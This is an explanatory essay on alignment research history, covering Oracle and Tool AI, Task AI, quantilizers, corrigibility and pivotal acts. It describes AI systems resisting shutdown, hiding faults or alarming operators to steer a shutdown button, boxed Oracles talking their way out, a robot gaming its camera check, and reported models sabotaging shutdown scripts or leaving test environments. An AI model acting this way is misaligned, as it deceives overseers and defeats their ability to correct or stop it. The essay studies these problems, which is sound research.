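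Researchers had already studied a similar idea called Oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examine various methods of controlling one and find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

Karnofsky thought they had assumed that an Oracle is an agent trapped in a box, with goals that its keepers have to hold in check. Such an AI might try to talk its way out. Yudkowsky had played one over a text link in his AI-Box Experiment and persuaded some volunteers to release him. If Karnofsky was right that a tool has no goals, it wouldn't try to get out.

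Some dangers come from the answers themselves, however, and boxing the Oracle does not prevent them. Suppose a government asks an Oracle whether a shaky bank will fail this month, and plans to publish the answer. If the Oracle says no, the bank has a 10% chance of failing, so the answer has a 90% chance of being right. If it says yes, everybody withdraws their money and the bank is certain to fail. An Oracle that picks the answer most likely to be correct will say yes and cause the bank to fail.

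A tool can have the same problem, depending on what its prediction function predicts. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection distinguished between what happens if people carry out a plan and what happens if the program displays it. If the tool's prediction leaves out the effects of displaying its answer, it won't favor "yes" just because saying "yes" would make it true. But it may then say "no" about a bank that fails because the public heard that somebody had asked. The builders of a tool still have to choose what it should predict.

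Tallinn had asked what would happen if somebody gave an Oracle an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP. A system that seeks the answer by any means might take over more and more computers to find it. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable test for an Oracle that might be unsafe, but didn't think it applied to a program that can use only the hardware and data it already has.

Tallinn also worried that it would take little work to turn an Oracle into a system that acts. Somebody could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the Oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. The Oracle would still only be answering questions. When Tallinn asked whether such an addition would be trivial, Karnofsky said "Probably though not definitely."

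### Bostrom's four classes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared tools and Oracles with AIs that act. He gave each kind its own strengths and dangers:

| Kind of AI | What it does | What helps to control it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Its keepers can box it in, limit its ambitions and compare it with other Oracles | It gives its operator great power and little protection against using it foolishly |
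| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | It can show a preview before it acts | It may misunderstand the command, or the operator may give a foolish one |
| Sovereign | Pursues open-ended goals in the world | Very little after launch, though its design can guard against misuse | Its builders have to get its goals right the first time |
| Tool | Performs its function without goals of its own | A box may help, depending on the design | A powerful search can find a harmful solution, or a harmful way of looking for one |

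Bostrom thought the differences between these classes were smaller than they look. A calculator is a superhuman Oracle for arithmetic, but an Oracle that can answer any question in ordinary language has to understand a great deal about people. Anyone who can build that can probably also build an AI that understands what people mean by a command. So a team that can't build a safe genie may not be able to build a general Oracle either.

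Bostrom's objection to tools was close to Yudkowsky's. *Superintelligence 16*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, summarises it as the claim that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. Bostrom gave a real example in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. They left out a component that seemed essential, but the search found a circuit that worked by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The search found this design without having any goal of using those computers, and nobody had thought to rule them out.

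Bostrom also argued that an agent can be easier to predict than a tool. If an agent's builders keep its goals separate from its beliefs, they can examine the goals and work out roughly what it will try to achieve. A tool that finds its answers through a long, improvised search may have no part that is as easy to inspect. The agent has this advantage only if its builders can read its goals and have chosen them well, which were the hard parts of the Friendly AI plan.

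### Why people turn tools into agents

Even a safe tool might soon become an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, considers a tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's money, energy and influence. The AI is one of the owner's most valuable resources, so the best plan will probably use it. In the vaccine example, a plan in which the AI reorders supplies every hour may save more people than one that relies on a monthly committee meeting. If the ministry adopts that plan, it turns its tool into an agent. A related post, *Tools versus agents*, adds that plans may score better if they lead people to ask the AI for more advice.

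The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case against Tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A company that lets its AI act will beat one that doesn't, because a person who has to approve every action slows the system down and costs money. The clearest example is share trading, where a program that waits for a human misses the trade.

Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to run an experiment or look something up, while a tool is limited to what people give it. This challenged Karnofsky's assumption that removing a system's power to act would leave its intelligence unchanged.

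A system administrator had described the same pressure in a comment on Karnofsky's critique. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned through many errors how to stop such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him. Human approval is most useful while a program makes frequent mistakes, and people drop it when mistakes become rare, which is the wrong time if the remaining mistakes are also the largest.

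### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get the benefits of a superintelligence without building one unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that studies of superintelligence usually treat it as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers, while AI developers were mostly producing systems that perform particular tasks. He thought that enough of these systems together could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence.

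A ministry that used AI services might have one system propose vaccines, another predict their effects and a third look for faults, while its officials decided what to do. None of the systems would need long-term plans, and each would stop when its job was done. Finding the kidney damage would count as success for the third system, so the ministry would be more likely to hear about it. But if all three systems had learned from the same data, they might miss the same problem.

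Drexler also applied this to AI research. Some services could help people design better services, and progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. This undermines the institute's early picture of a seed AI that gets ahead of everyone else by improving its own code. The danger would be spread across an industry, and researchers could examine each service before using it.

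Services are easy to combine, though, and somebody could turn them into an agent. Drexler accepted this. In a later statement quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that he took the importance of worries about agents as given. His model explains how people could manage without a superintelligent agent, but not how to stop somebody from building one.

### What the AI companies chose

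Language models, which learn by predicting text, surprised both sides. A single model could translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject, although its developers had not given it goals to pursue in the world. So an AI can be quite general without being much of an agent, as Karnofsky had expected. But nobody could read the model's reasoning as easily as a route on a map.

People began turning these models into agents almost immediately. According to a comment under *AGI isn’t just a technology*, within a few weeks in June 2020 somebody had connected OpenAI's model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Google's LaMDA and other models then got access to the live internet, and a start-up called Adept set out to turn language models into agents. OpenAI later let its models browse the web, run the code they wrote and use other companies' services.

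AI companies now sell their models as agents and train them to act. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. It adds that models trained to solve harder problems tend to become more driven, whether or not their makers intend it. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

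This shows that Branwen was right that companies would choose agents over tools, and that Karnofsky was wrong if he expected tools to remain the normal form of AI. We still don't know whether a superintelligent tool would be safe, since nobody has built one.

Keeping AI limited to tools would now require a deliberate restriction, and somebody would need the power to enforce it on every company and government that could build an agent. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the economic effects of restricting AI to tools that assist people, compared with allowing agents that can do human work and copy themselves.

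## Task AI: an AI limited to bounded jobs

Around 2015 the institute began to favour an AI that acts in the world but only on jobs that people give it, and that stops when it has finished each one. Yudkowsky called this a task-based or task-directed AGI, and Bostrom called it a genie. It falls between a Sovereign and an AI that only answers questions, which can't stop anyone from building one that acts. A Sovereign could, but its builders would have to be right about every goal it will ever pursue.

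Yudkowsky used the reference website Arbital for his writing on alignment. Its article *Task-directed AGI* defines a task as an order that an AI can carry out completely with a limited amount of work and resources. "Paint this car pink" is a task, provided the AI gains nothing by continuing once the car is pink. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't, because more work always produces more paperclips.

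If operators want a Task AI to find a cure for cancer, they still have to explain that it mustn't kill the patients, but they don't have to describe everything humans value. They have already decided that a cure is worth having, so the AI doesn't need to work out what would be good for humanity in the long run. It can stop and ask them when an instruction is unclear. It also needs only enough ability for the job, while a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Even so, Yudkowsky thought a Task AI might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

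*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the argument in more everyday terms. A Sovereign would be wonderful, but nobody expects to get one right on the first attempt, or even the thousandth. So the programmers admit that they will make mistakes and try to build an AI that lets them fix those mistakes.

In a discussion with Paul Christiano under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a Sovereign is much harder to build than a Task AI. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify, and to keep doing it after it has changed its own code. A Task AI would also have to do both, so in that case building a Sovereign instead might add only 1% to the work.

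He also advised people to think about Sovereigns first, even if they never meant to build one. Someone who starts with a limited AI may assume that its limits remove a problem and never examine it. Starting with a Sovereign gives a fuller list of problems to check against the limited design.

### When the institute changed its aim

On 15 March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on the parts of a Task AI.

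The idea is probably older. The machine-written timeline in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* dates the Arbital article to 9 June 2015, based on the date on a copy of the page. That date is plausible, but it shows when Yudkowsky began writing the idea up, and the institute may have adopted it at a different time. The timeline also suggests that Bostrom's 2014 book prompted the change, but this is only a guess from the order of events. In October 2014 MIRI announced its paper on AIs that accept correction, but a team building a Sovereign would have wanted that research too, so the announcement doesn't show that the institute had adopted the idea by then.

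Eli Tyre remembers "an intentional switch, around 2016", though he isn't confident of the date. According to him, the institute stopped trying to design a Sovereign that would carry out CEV and aimed instead for an AI that accepts correction and has just enough scientific and engineering ability to stabilise the world. Afterwards a team of researchers, probably running as uploads, would solve the full problem of Friendliness. If Tyre is right, the institute had only postponed the Sovereign.

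These sources are consistent with a change of aim during 2015 and early 2016, but nobody has produced a decision or an announcement from those years. One commenter in the same discussion, who entered the field later, recalls thinking mostly about tasks and treating the Sovereign as a good test case for thought experiments.

### What "just paint the cars pink" involves

Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that people could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. It mustn't fill the galaxy with tiny pink cars, paint everything in sight in case some of it is a car, run over anyone in the way, or choose a poisonous paint because it's cheaper.

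The operators first have to communicate the job to the AI. If they hold a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam, the AI receives only a grid of coloured dots. It might conclude that its job is to see more pink dots, or to make people show it more pictures. Christiano relayed a real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to put a block into a slot, but the robot held the block where it only looked to the cameras as though it was in the slot. The team fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

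A related mistake is to learn about the teacher instead of the subject. Suppose one operator holds up fruits and another presses a button whenever the fruit is a strawberry. The AI could learn the concept "strawberries" or the concept "whatever makes that person press the button", since both fit everything it has seen. An AI that has learned the second concept may study the person and find a way to get the button pressed without any strawberries. Yudkowsky compared the problem to getting somebody to look at what you are pointing at instead of at your finger.

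He hoped that cautious learning would help. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also includes 1,000,001. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and includes far fewer numbers. An AI that had learned in this way from twenty burritos would make a twenty-first much like them. Nobody would have to think of showing it a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example.

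When two simple rules fit the examples equally well, the AI should notice and ask which one the operators meant. In the story about the tank detector, it would ask whether they cared about tanks or the weather. But it can't ask about everything, so it has to judge which uncertainties matter. It also has to ask without steering the operators towards an answer.

Unwanted side effects are harder to prevent, because the operators can't list them all. Yudkowsky's idea was to have the AI avoid all large changes to the world, good or bad, or check them with the operators first. "Large" may be easier to define than "bad". In the example of the vaccine that destroys people's kidneys, a good measure of impact might have flagged the change in millions of kidneys even though nobody had mentioned them. This would work only if the AI had predicted the damage.

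With a poor measure of impact, an AI designed to change as little as possible might freeze everything within reach, alter people's brains so that they don't notice the pink cars, or cure a disease and then cancel out the benefits of the cure. The AI also needs an abort button that stops everything it has started. If it has released machines that copy themselves, switching off the AI alone leaves them running. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to use plans that it could quickly turn into low-impact ones at any moment.

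Christiano thought people should leave most of this list to machine learning. A human would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. He accepted that some parts might need special work, but found it strange to start with them before setting up the learning problem. He was hopeful about this approach only where people have some way, however slow, to check whether something really is a burrito. Yudkowsky expected this kind of learning to go wrong in ways its designers wouldn't notice, so he wanted to solve each part deliberately.

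### Trying only as hard as the job needs

In a talk that MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces, Yudkowsky considered how to make an advanced AI fill a cauldron. The example comes from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it floods the workshop.

Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0, so that there is no reward for overfilling it. There is still no limit to the effort the broom could put in, because it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full and can always try to become surer. One trip to the well might make it 99% sure, another bucket 99.9%, and posting guards around the cauldron 99.99%.

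If the builders told the broom to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it could still accept a plan to build a second AI that fills cauldrons regardless of the consequences. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* points out that a limited goal isn't enough if any process inside the AI is unlimited. For instance, a routine that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible could keep demanding resources long after the cauldron was full.

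Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the institute, proposed a more precise limit called a quantilizer, which MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, and ranks them by how well they do the job. It then picks an action at random from the best fraction *q* of the distribution, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities.

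The quantilizer's expected harm has a guaranteed limit, even if nobody can recognise which actions are harmful. If a human would take some action with probability *p*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*/*q*. This applies to harmful actions too, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the human's. Suppose the trusted human causes a disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses from the best hundredth of actions (*q* = 0.01) causes one at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand.

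The guarantee weakens as the job gets harder. If only one action in ten thousand would do the job, *q* has to be about that small, and the limit on the probability of disaster rises to one in a hundred. If only one action in a billion would do it, the limit is a one-in-a-million risk multiplied by a billion, which is 1,000. No probability can exceed 1, so the guarantee gives no protection. The institute wanted a Task AI for something that no human could do, and a human acting as usual would almost never hit on the right action.

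One critic argued that a quantilizer is nearly the same as a perfect optimiser that can send only a very short message. Choosing the best of 100 actions takes about 7 yes-or-no decisions, and choosing the best of a billion takes about 30. The critic thought the institute had already rejected controlling an AI by limiting the length of its messages, and so considered quantilizers a failure.

A quantilizer's added risk can also compound over repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular choices, and a human makes each one time in a thousand. The human's risk is one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 might make each choice one time in ten, which raises the risk to one in a hundred. That is 10,000 times the human's risk, even though each choice is only 100 times as likely.

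Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where everyday actions often have very good or very bad results. But they do help with the problem of a cauldron-filling AI that builds a ruthless assistant, because if people hardly ever hand their decisions to such a machine, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either.

### A button that the AI doesn't mind

The operators must also be able to stop the job halfway. The institute called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked for an AI that at least tolerates people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate those people. They also wanted it to repair its safety mechanisms, or report that they are broken, and to ensure that any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

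They rejected two obvious methods. The first was to penalize the AI for lying and for blocking the off switch. The AI would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would look for a way to do so that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to make the AI unsure of its goal so that it would learn from people. An AI whose goal is to satisfy people might be willing to learn which drugs they find most satisfying, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

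Soares and colleagues then studied a much smaller problem, an AI with a single shutdown button. A solution had to meet five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get people to press it.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey the button as well.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

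In the model, the AI acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the AI acts again. The AI gets its normal score if they don't press it and a separate reward for shutting down if they do. The AI's behavior therefore depends on the size of that reward, as an example with invented numbers shows.

An AI has found a fault in itself. If it works honestly, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button, and it scores 10 if they don't. It could instead hide the fault, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or do something alarming, which raises it to 90%. Either trick lowers its normal score by one point. The table gives its expected score for each choice.

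| Reward for shutting down | Work honestly | Hide the fault | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The AI does best by hiding the fault if the reward is low, and by frightening people into shutting it down if the reward is high. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise whenever tricks like these are available and the reward is low or high enough. A high reward could be very dangerous, because an AI that can't reach the shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make somebody else press it.

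Setting the shutdown reward equal to the most the AI could earn by working solves the problem in this example, but the balance is easily upset. If a paint shortage limits the AI to a score of 4, a shutdown worth 10 becomes attractive again.

Stuart Armstrong's answer was utility indifference, which adjusts the reward to the AI's situation. Let *N(a)* be the score that the AI expects after action *a* if nobody presses the button, and let *p* be the chance that somebody does. The AI receives whatever compensation makes a press worth exactly *N(a)* as well. Its expected score is then

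(1 − *p*) · *N(a)* + *p* · *N(a)* = *N(a)*

and the chance of a press has dropped out. The AI gains nothing by changing that chance, so it seems to have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one.

An indifferent AI also has no reason to look after the button, because it plans as though nobody will ever press it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an AI that wants to keep its button working even when it can change its own code. If a helper robot that obeys the button costs slightly more to build than one that doesn't, the indifferent AI builds the cheaper robot, and the fourth condition fails.

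The AI may also find a way to cause a press after all. Suppose a safe plan would score 12, while a risky one has an even chance of scoring 20 or 0, an average of 10. The AI can arrange for the programmers to press the button whenever the risky plan fails. The plan has then succeeded whenever nobody presses it, so *N(a)* is 20 and the AI prefers the risky plan. Researchers call this "managing the news". Soares and colleagues considered several such proposals and found none that met all their conditions.

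### Why accepting shutdown conflicts with other goals

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later statement of the institute's position, sums up the difficulty of getting an AI to accept shutdown with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running. A bounded job removes this reason to avoid shutdown only once the job is finished. If the job is to paint every car pink, the AI loses nothing by shutting down when all the cars are pink, but shutting down while half are still blue would leave the job unfinished.

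One response, proposed in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), is to build an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Its operators could promise to shut it down once it has finished their job. If it escapes their control and reaches its own off switch, it shuts itself down without hurting anyone. The obvious worry is that the AI will alarm people so that they shut it down (the last row of the table). The paper argues that this is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. Much depends on whether the AI can always reach the off switch more easily than it can threaten somebody.

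Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, researchers had usually tried to build an AI that was corrigible but also pursued something useful, such as curing cancer. If the two conflict, the AI has a reason to get rid of its corrigibility. An AI whose only goal is to keep people in charge has no such reason, and it would cure cancer because they asked it to. Harms considers this a high-risk strategy, to be used only if people insist on building superintelligence. Developers would still have to get an AI to learn exactly this goal.

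Other critics think the institute made the problem too hard by looking for a formula that would hold at any level of intelligence. One commenter argued that corrigibility just means that people can change an AI's present goals, and that they can preserve that ability at each step if AI improves gradually. This is the same argument Goertzel makes for experimenting, and it also depends on how fast AI improves.

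### Shutdown tests on current models

Researchers can now test whether real systems let people switch them off. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some language models had interfered with a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems. The models may simply have put the problems ahead of the shutdown, so the result doesn't necessarily show a drive to survive.

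An AI's motive for resisting shutdown matters less for a Task AI than it seems. Its operators will have told it both to finish the job and to stop when told, and they need it to stop even in the middle of a job. If it obeys only when they have correctly worded which order takes priority, they have to get the wording right before they need to shut it down. Tests on today's models can't show what a much more capable AI would do if it had worked out how to avoid being stopped.

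People have also argued over a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. Defenders of the institute's view said that well-informed people had been predicting this since the 2000s. A critic complained that the same people dismiss contrary evidence from language models because they consider the models too stupid to count. The complaint is reasonable, because anyone who treats resistance in today's models as evidence about superintelligence should also count their compliance.

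### Whether a useful job can be a safe one

The design relies on an AI being good enough at one job to matter without being dangerously good at everything else. Yudkowsky himself lists reasons to doubt this in *Limited AGI*. More power and intelligence help with nearly any job, so the AI would constantly have a reason to seek them. Its builders also can't simply leave out a dangerous skill, because the AI can often work it out from more general ones.

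Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long online conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky compared it to teaching a system to drive red cars. A system that drives red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't remove its ability to drive them. Yudkowsky thought the skills needed for a decisive piece of engineering overlap in the same way with those needed to outwit people.

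Richard Ngo doubted that the overlap was so large. He thought an AI trained only to prove theorems might become far better at mathematics than any human without having any goals in the outside world. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, could already do some reasoning without being much of an agent. He also argued that evolution had shaped human brains for things like taking over the tribe and hardly at all for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at seizing power.

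Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this last point, but replied that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate how far they can push the science without getting the rest. He allowed one exception: if aliens promised to save the world in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, a system that had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns might find the proof without thinking deeply enough to be dangerous. He also thought that an AI as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, probably wouldn't destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

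They disagreed about how much useful work lies between those two levels. Ngo hoped there was enough for AIs to help solve alignment before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought alignment was one of the worst jobs to give them, since it involves writing AI code and understanding human psychology in great detail. He preferred to have AIs do engineering, which he considered less dangerous, though still lethally so.

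He therefore answered the objection by proposing to choose the job carefully and keep the AI away from every subject the job doesn't require. If anybody ever found a workable design, he expected it to be about 98% "don't think about these topics" and 2% thinking about a dangerous topic without finding a strategy that kills everyone. The Arbital article describes one such design, a "behaviorist genie", which might understand materials well enough to invent nanotechnology but would barely model human minds. This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its operators, but also harder for it to guess what they meant, so they would have to specify the job more exactly.

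Neither of them could point to an AI that had done a large enough job, and it is still unclear how much an AI's reasoning can improve without a matching increase in agency.

### Judgement that people would have to supply

Christiano also objected that requiring people to approve every important decision would soon slow everything down, especially when they need advice from other AIs that also have to wait for approval. He suggested changing any safe Task AI that consults its operators so that it consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what they would say. If the original is safe and the predictions are accurate, the faster version should be safe as well, and even a moderately good predictor wouldn't expect people to order their own deaths.

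Yudkowsky replied that this took too much for granted. A powerful search for plans that people would approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill everybody, even though the AI had predicted their approval correctly. Yudkowsky said that if Christiano could write down a design that did something decisive and killed people only when it made a false prediction, Christiano would have solved Friendly AI in principle.

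Yudkowsky also wanted people involved because they have instincts about some questions that intelligence alone doesn't settle, such as how to respond to threats. Suppose somebody threatens to strip the paint off a million cars unless the car-painting AI gives them access to its computers. An AI that always does whatever leads to the most pink cars may give in, and then anyone can control it by threatening cars. Most people are reluctant to reward blackmail, even if they have never thought about decision theory. The builders of a Task AI have to either give it a sound theory of such choices or have it refer those choices to somebody with that reluctance.

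One part of Wei Dai's argument about philosophy still applies to a Task AI: a flaw in how the AI makes decisions could let somebody else control it. Referring hard cases to people helps if the AI recognises those cases and has time to wait. Christiano's faster version removes some of that protection, because the AI would also have to predict the operators' reluctance.

The Arbital article also describes a drawback of keeping people in charge. The operators of a Task AI have special power as soon as it works, and they are tempted to favour themselves each time they choose its next job. The builders of a Sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are writing its goals, when they may not yet have any special power.

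## The pivotal act: what the limited AI would be for

A limited AI protects people from other AIs only if its operators give it a job that does so. Yudkowsky called such a job a pivotal act, and in Arbital's *Pivotal act* he treated choosing the job as the central question about limited AI. It is easy to make something that is merely safe. His examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither would stop a careless company from building an AI that kills everybody. The builders need to find a job for their AI that would stop the company, and that the AI could do without being nearly as dangerous as a Sovereign.

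The plan is for a careful project to get a Task AI working before anyone builds a catastrophic AI. The operators give the Task AI one large job that, once finished, prevents any other project from building a catastrophic AI. This ends the acute risk period, the time during which some project could cause a catastrophe by building a misaligned AGI. People can then take as long as they need to solve alignment and decide what they want from the long-term future. The Task AI only does the job, so what happens afterwards depends on which job the operators choose and how long its effects last.

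### What counts as pivotal

Arbital now defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, the act must either secure a good outcome for humanity or make one drastically more likely.

The LessWrong writer Raemon (2022) dates the Arbital article to 2015 in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. Raemon did not hear people discuss the term until 2020, and saw it spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, including the one between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

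Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, such as an AI wiping out humanity. This made it hard to discuss how difficult pivotal acts are, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. On 16 November an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, changed the article to restrict the term to good events, which was how people already used it. The article now calls the bad events "existential catastrophes" and uses "astronomically significant event" for both kinds.

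Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. He expected the temptation when somebody's project turned out to matter less than they had hoped. For example, researchers might box in an Oracle so tightly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance, with a machine checking each proof and then discarding it. Nobody knows how to save the world with this Oracle, but its supporters may call it pivotal because it would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. Many other things advance mathematics too, so the Oracle would hardly change humanity's chances.

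He also worried about how people would spend research money. If a funder offers grants for "AI safety", somebody may propose a paper on unemployed truck drivers because they know they can finish it. They can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Even if each step is true, the paper won't do much to prevent a catastrophe.

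Arbital sorts its examples as follows:

| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Making the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced; a limited AI that uploads people and runs them fast, prevents hostile superintelligences, or provides nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120 |
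| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market; a very expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points but is unreliable in people who are already very clever |

The institute applied the same standard in private. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a participant in its discussions, apparently Jessica Taylor, recalls suggesting that an AI could make billions of dollars and being told that the act had to be much bigger. A billion dollars would pay for a lot of alignment research, but the careless projects would carry on as before.

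Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are harmless, a few are black aces (superintelligences that ruin everything), and a few are red aces (good superintelligences). Dealing stops at the first ace. If the deck has nine black aces and one red, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. Adding harmless cards or dealing more slowly delays the first ace but doesn't change that chance. Yudkowsky would call a card pivotal if it made 90% of the aces red, but not if it raised the share from 50% to 51%, though that would still be highly desirable.

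By this standard, a delay is valuable only if people use it to improve their chances. Raemon complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that held AGI back for a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan. If somebody has a plan that will succeed provided humanity survives six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until someone finds one.

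### Uploading the researchers

Arbital's most detailed example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds a device for scanning human brains. The operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that speed, twenty years of work takes less than 18 hours. If the nearest rival is six months from building a catastrophic AI, the uploaded researchers have 5,000 years of subjective time to solve alignment first, and the operators don't have to stop anyone or destroy anything.

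The researchers might still fail. They would also have to work mostly on theory, because experiments in the outside world wouldn't speed up with them. They would wait more than 800 subjective years for the result of a month-long training run. This is a serious limitation if alignment needs many cycles of trial and error, and a smaller one if Yudkowsky was right that it needs a better theory.

A comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests another use for the uploads. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would cause less damage than destroying computers everywhere, and the commenter hopes it would also be easier to align.

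But the uploads may not stay united for long enough. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg (2024) imagines a limited AI that uploads several generations of enhanced people and removes all outside competition. The newest generation realises that its values have drifted, which gives it a reason to act fast. One faction then takes a calculated risk and launches an AI with a goal that nobody has properly analysed. At 10,000 times normal speed, a thousand years of politics among the uploads would take about five weeks.

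The job is also hard to reconcile with the safety measures. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is safer because it barely models human minds, but the job requires it to design a machine that copies them. He supposed that it could do this without simulating whole brains as tests, but nobody knows whether that is possible. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes also includes a detailed brain scan leading to an unaligned AI. The operators would need to make roughly this kind of scan and ensure that nobody misused it.

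### Stopping the other projects

Another candidate on the list is to prevent all hostile superintelligences. This describes the plan's goal, but not what the AI would do to achieve it. Arbital adds that "in the nice case" the prevention is temporary and does only an acceptable amount of damage, which leaves open what the operators should accept if the nice case isn't available.

Prevention also has to be extremely thorough. To use invented numbers, suppose 200 projects could each build a catastrophic AI, and the act has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops them all is only about 13%, so an act that works against nearly every project may not be enough.

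Nanotechnology counts as a pivotal act only if it gives the operators a direct way to achieve one of the other results. Knowing how to build tiny machines doesn't by itself stop a rival or solve alignment, so the operators still need to choose what to build.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI that melts or burns every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most large AI models. He meant it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, with a slight overestimate. He didn't want anybody to do it, and he thought it would be needlessly hard to align an AI for the job, because it would have to find every GPU in a complicated and unpredictable world. He believed that every known pivotal act was politically unacceptable, so he chose one that he could honestly say he didn't recommend.

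The example is useful for testing alignment proposals. If somebody claims to have a safe design, Yudkowsky asks how it would help align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Often the answer is that the AI couldn't do anything on that scale, or that the method would no longer keep it safe if it could.

### How long the effects last

Even if the AI destroyed every GPU without hurting anyone, people would still know how to make GPUs and train models on them. Suppose the chip industry takes three years to recover and solving alignment takes twenty. The operators would have to destroy the GPUs seven times, because the race would restart each time the industry recovered.

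A Task AI was supposed to finish its job and stop. Here its operators would have to keep it available for two decades and use it whenever the factories recovered, which amounts to continuous enforcement until the alignment problem is solved. They also wouldn't know in advance how long that would take.

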